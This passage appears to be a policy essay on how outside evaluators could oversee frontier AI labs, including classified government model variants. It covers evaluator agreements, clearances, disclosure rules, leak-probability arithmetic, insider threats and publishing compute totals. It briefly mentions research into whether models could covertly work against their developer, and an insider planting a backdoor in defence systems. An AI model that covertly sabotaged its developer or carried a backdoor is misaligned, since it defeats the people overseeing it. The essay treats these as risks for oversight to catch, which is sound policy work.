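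OpenAI signed agreements with four assessors on 16 November. Each receives the access its assessment needs. *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026) argues that this falls short of what OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had pledged. METR will study misaligned behaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement-learning run so far. A team of six from Apollo Research will spend four months examining, among other things, whether OpenAI's models could covertly work against the company.

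Like the White House accord, these promises cannot give evaluators the clearances they would need for classified work. Giving evaluators the same access as employees does not help, because most employees cannot see classified work either. Representative Josh Gottheimer has said outside testers lack the clearances and capacity to replace government reviews, according to MeriTalk's *Gottheimer Pushes Mandatory AI Reviews, CISA Resources*. On 10 November he introduced a bill that would require developers to give the NSA access to certain models before release. Cleared staff would then do the testing, but they would work for an agency that is also a customer.

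Embedded evaluators might still see a government variant before it becomes secret. If a developer trains the variant on unclassified data in its own offices, and the evaluators' agreement covers that work, they could study the training. They could also notice a large block of computing power whose use nobody would explain.

Apollo Research's agreement with OpenAI contains a rule that could be adapted for classified work. Apollo's evaluators may publish what employees tell them only if OpenAI formally confirms it or they can establish it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, they may say so and explain how this limits their conclusions. An evaluator could likewise ask a developer to confirm that it had tested all its frontier models, including any made for governments. If the developer refused, the public would learn that the evaluator's conclusions had a gap. But if a model's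 existence were classified, even a carefully worded refusal might reveal it, and the agency it was made for would probably want the developer to refuse every such question in the same words.

### The case against wider access

Every design except the simplest certificate gives secrets to more people. Suppose each cleared person has a 0.1% chance of leaking in a given year, independently of the others. Adding ten inspectors to a programme with 1,000 people would raise the yearly chance of at least one leak from 63.2% to 63.6%. Adding them to a programme with ten people would double it, from about 1% to 2%. Inspection therefore adds the most risk, proportionately, to very small programmes, which also have the fewest potential whistleblowers.

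The example understates the danger in one respect. Unlike an engineer who works on a single programme, an inspector who visits 20 knows something about all of them. Agencies divide secret work into compartments to prevent one person from knowing about so many programmes, and a foreign intelligence service would try hard to recruit such an inspector.

Inspectors may also have other loyalties. In 1999 American newspapers reported that US intelligence had used UN weapons inspections in Iraq as cover for eavesdropping on the Iraqi government. A European ministry that let in American evaluators, or an American agency asked to admit European ones, could reasonably worry about similar spying.

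People who already have access are also a concern. Banks warned in an October letter that a malicious insider at an AI company could reveal military uses, steal weights or insert a backdoor into defence systems, according to IANS's *US senator warns of China threat in military AI models*. His letter cited the conviction of a former Google engineer for economic espionage but identified no new case at the Pentagon's suppliers. A central register would be another target. In 2015 the US government disclosed that hackers had stolen background-check records, including files about security clearances, on more than 21 million people.

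Totals can also reveal secrets. If a developer's classified compute rose from 5×10^26 operations one year to 9×10^26 the next, an adversary could guess that the developer had added a frontier-scale run. In 1999, CIA director George Tenet refused to release that year's total intelligence budget for a similar reason, arguing that a series of totals would reveal trends. Congress later disagreed, and since 2007 the government has published the total for its national intelligence programme each year.

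The budget is a helpful precedent, but it hides individual programmes better than a compute total would. It covers tens of billions of dollars and many activities, while a developer might do only one or two classified training runs a year. Overseers could reduce the risk of exposure by combining several developers' figures, publishing them in broad ranges or waiting two years to publish them. Each of these steps would also make it harder to notice a missing model in time to act.
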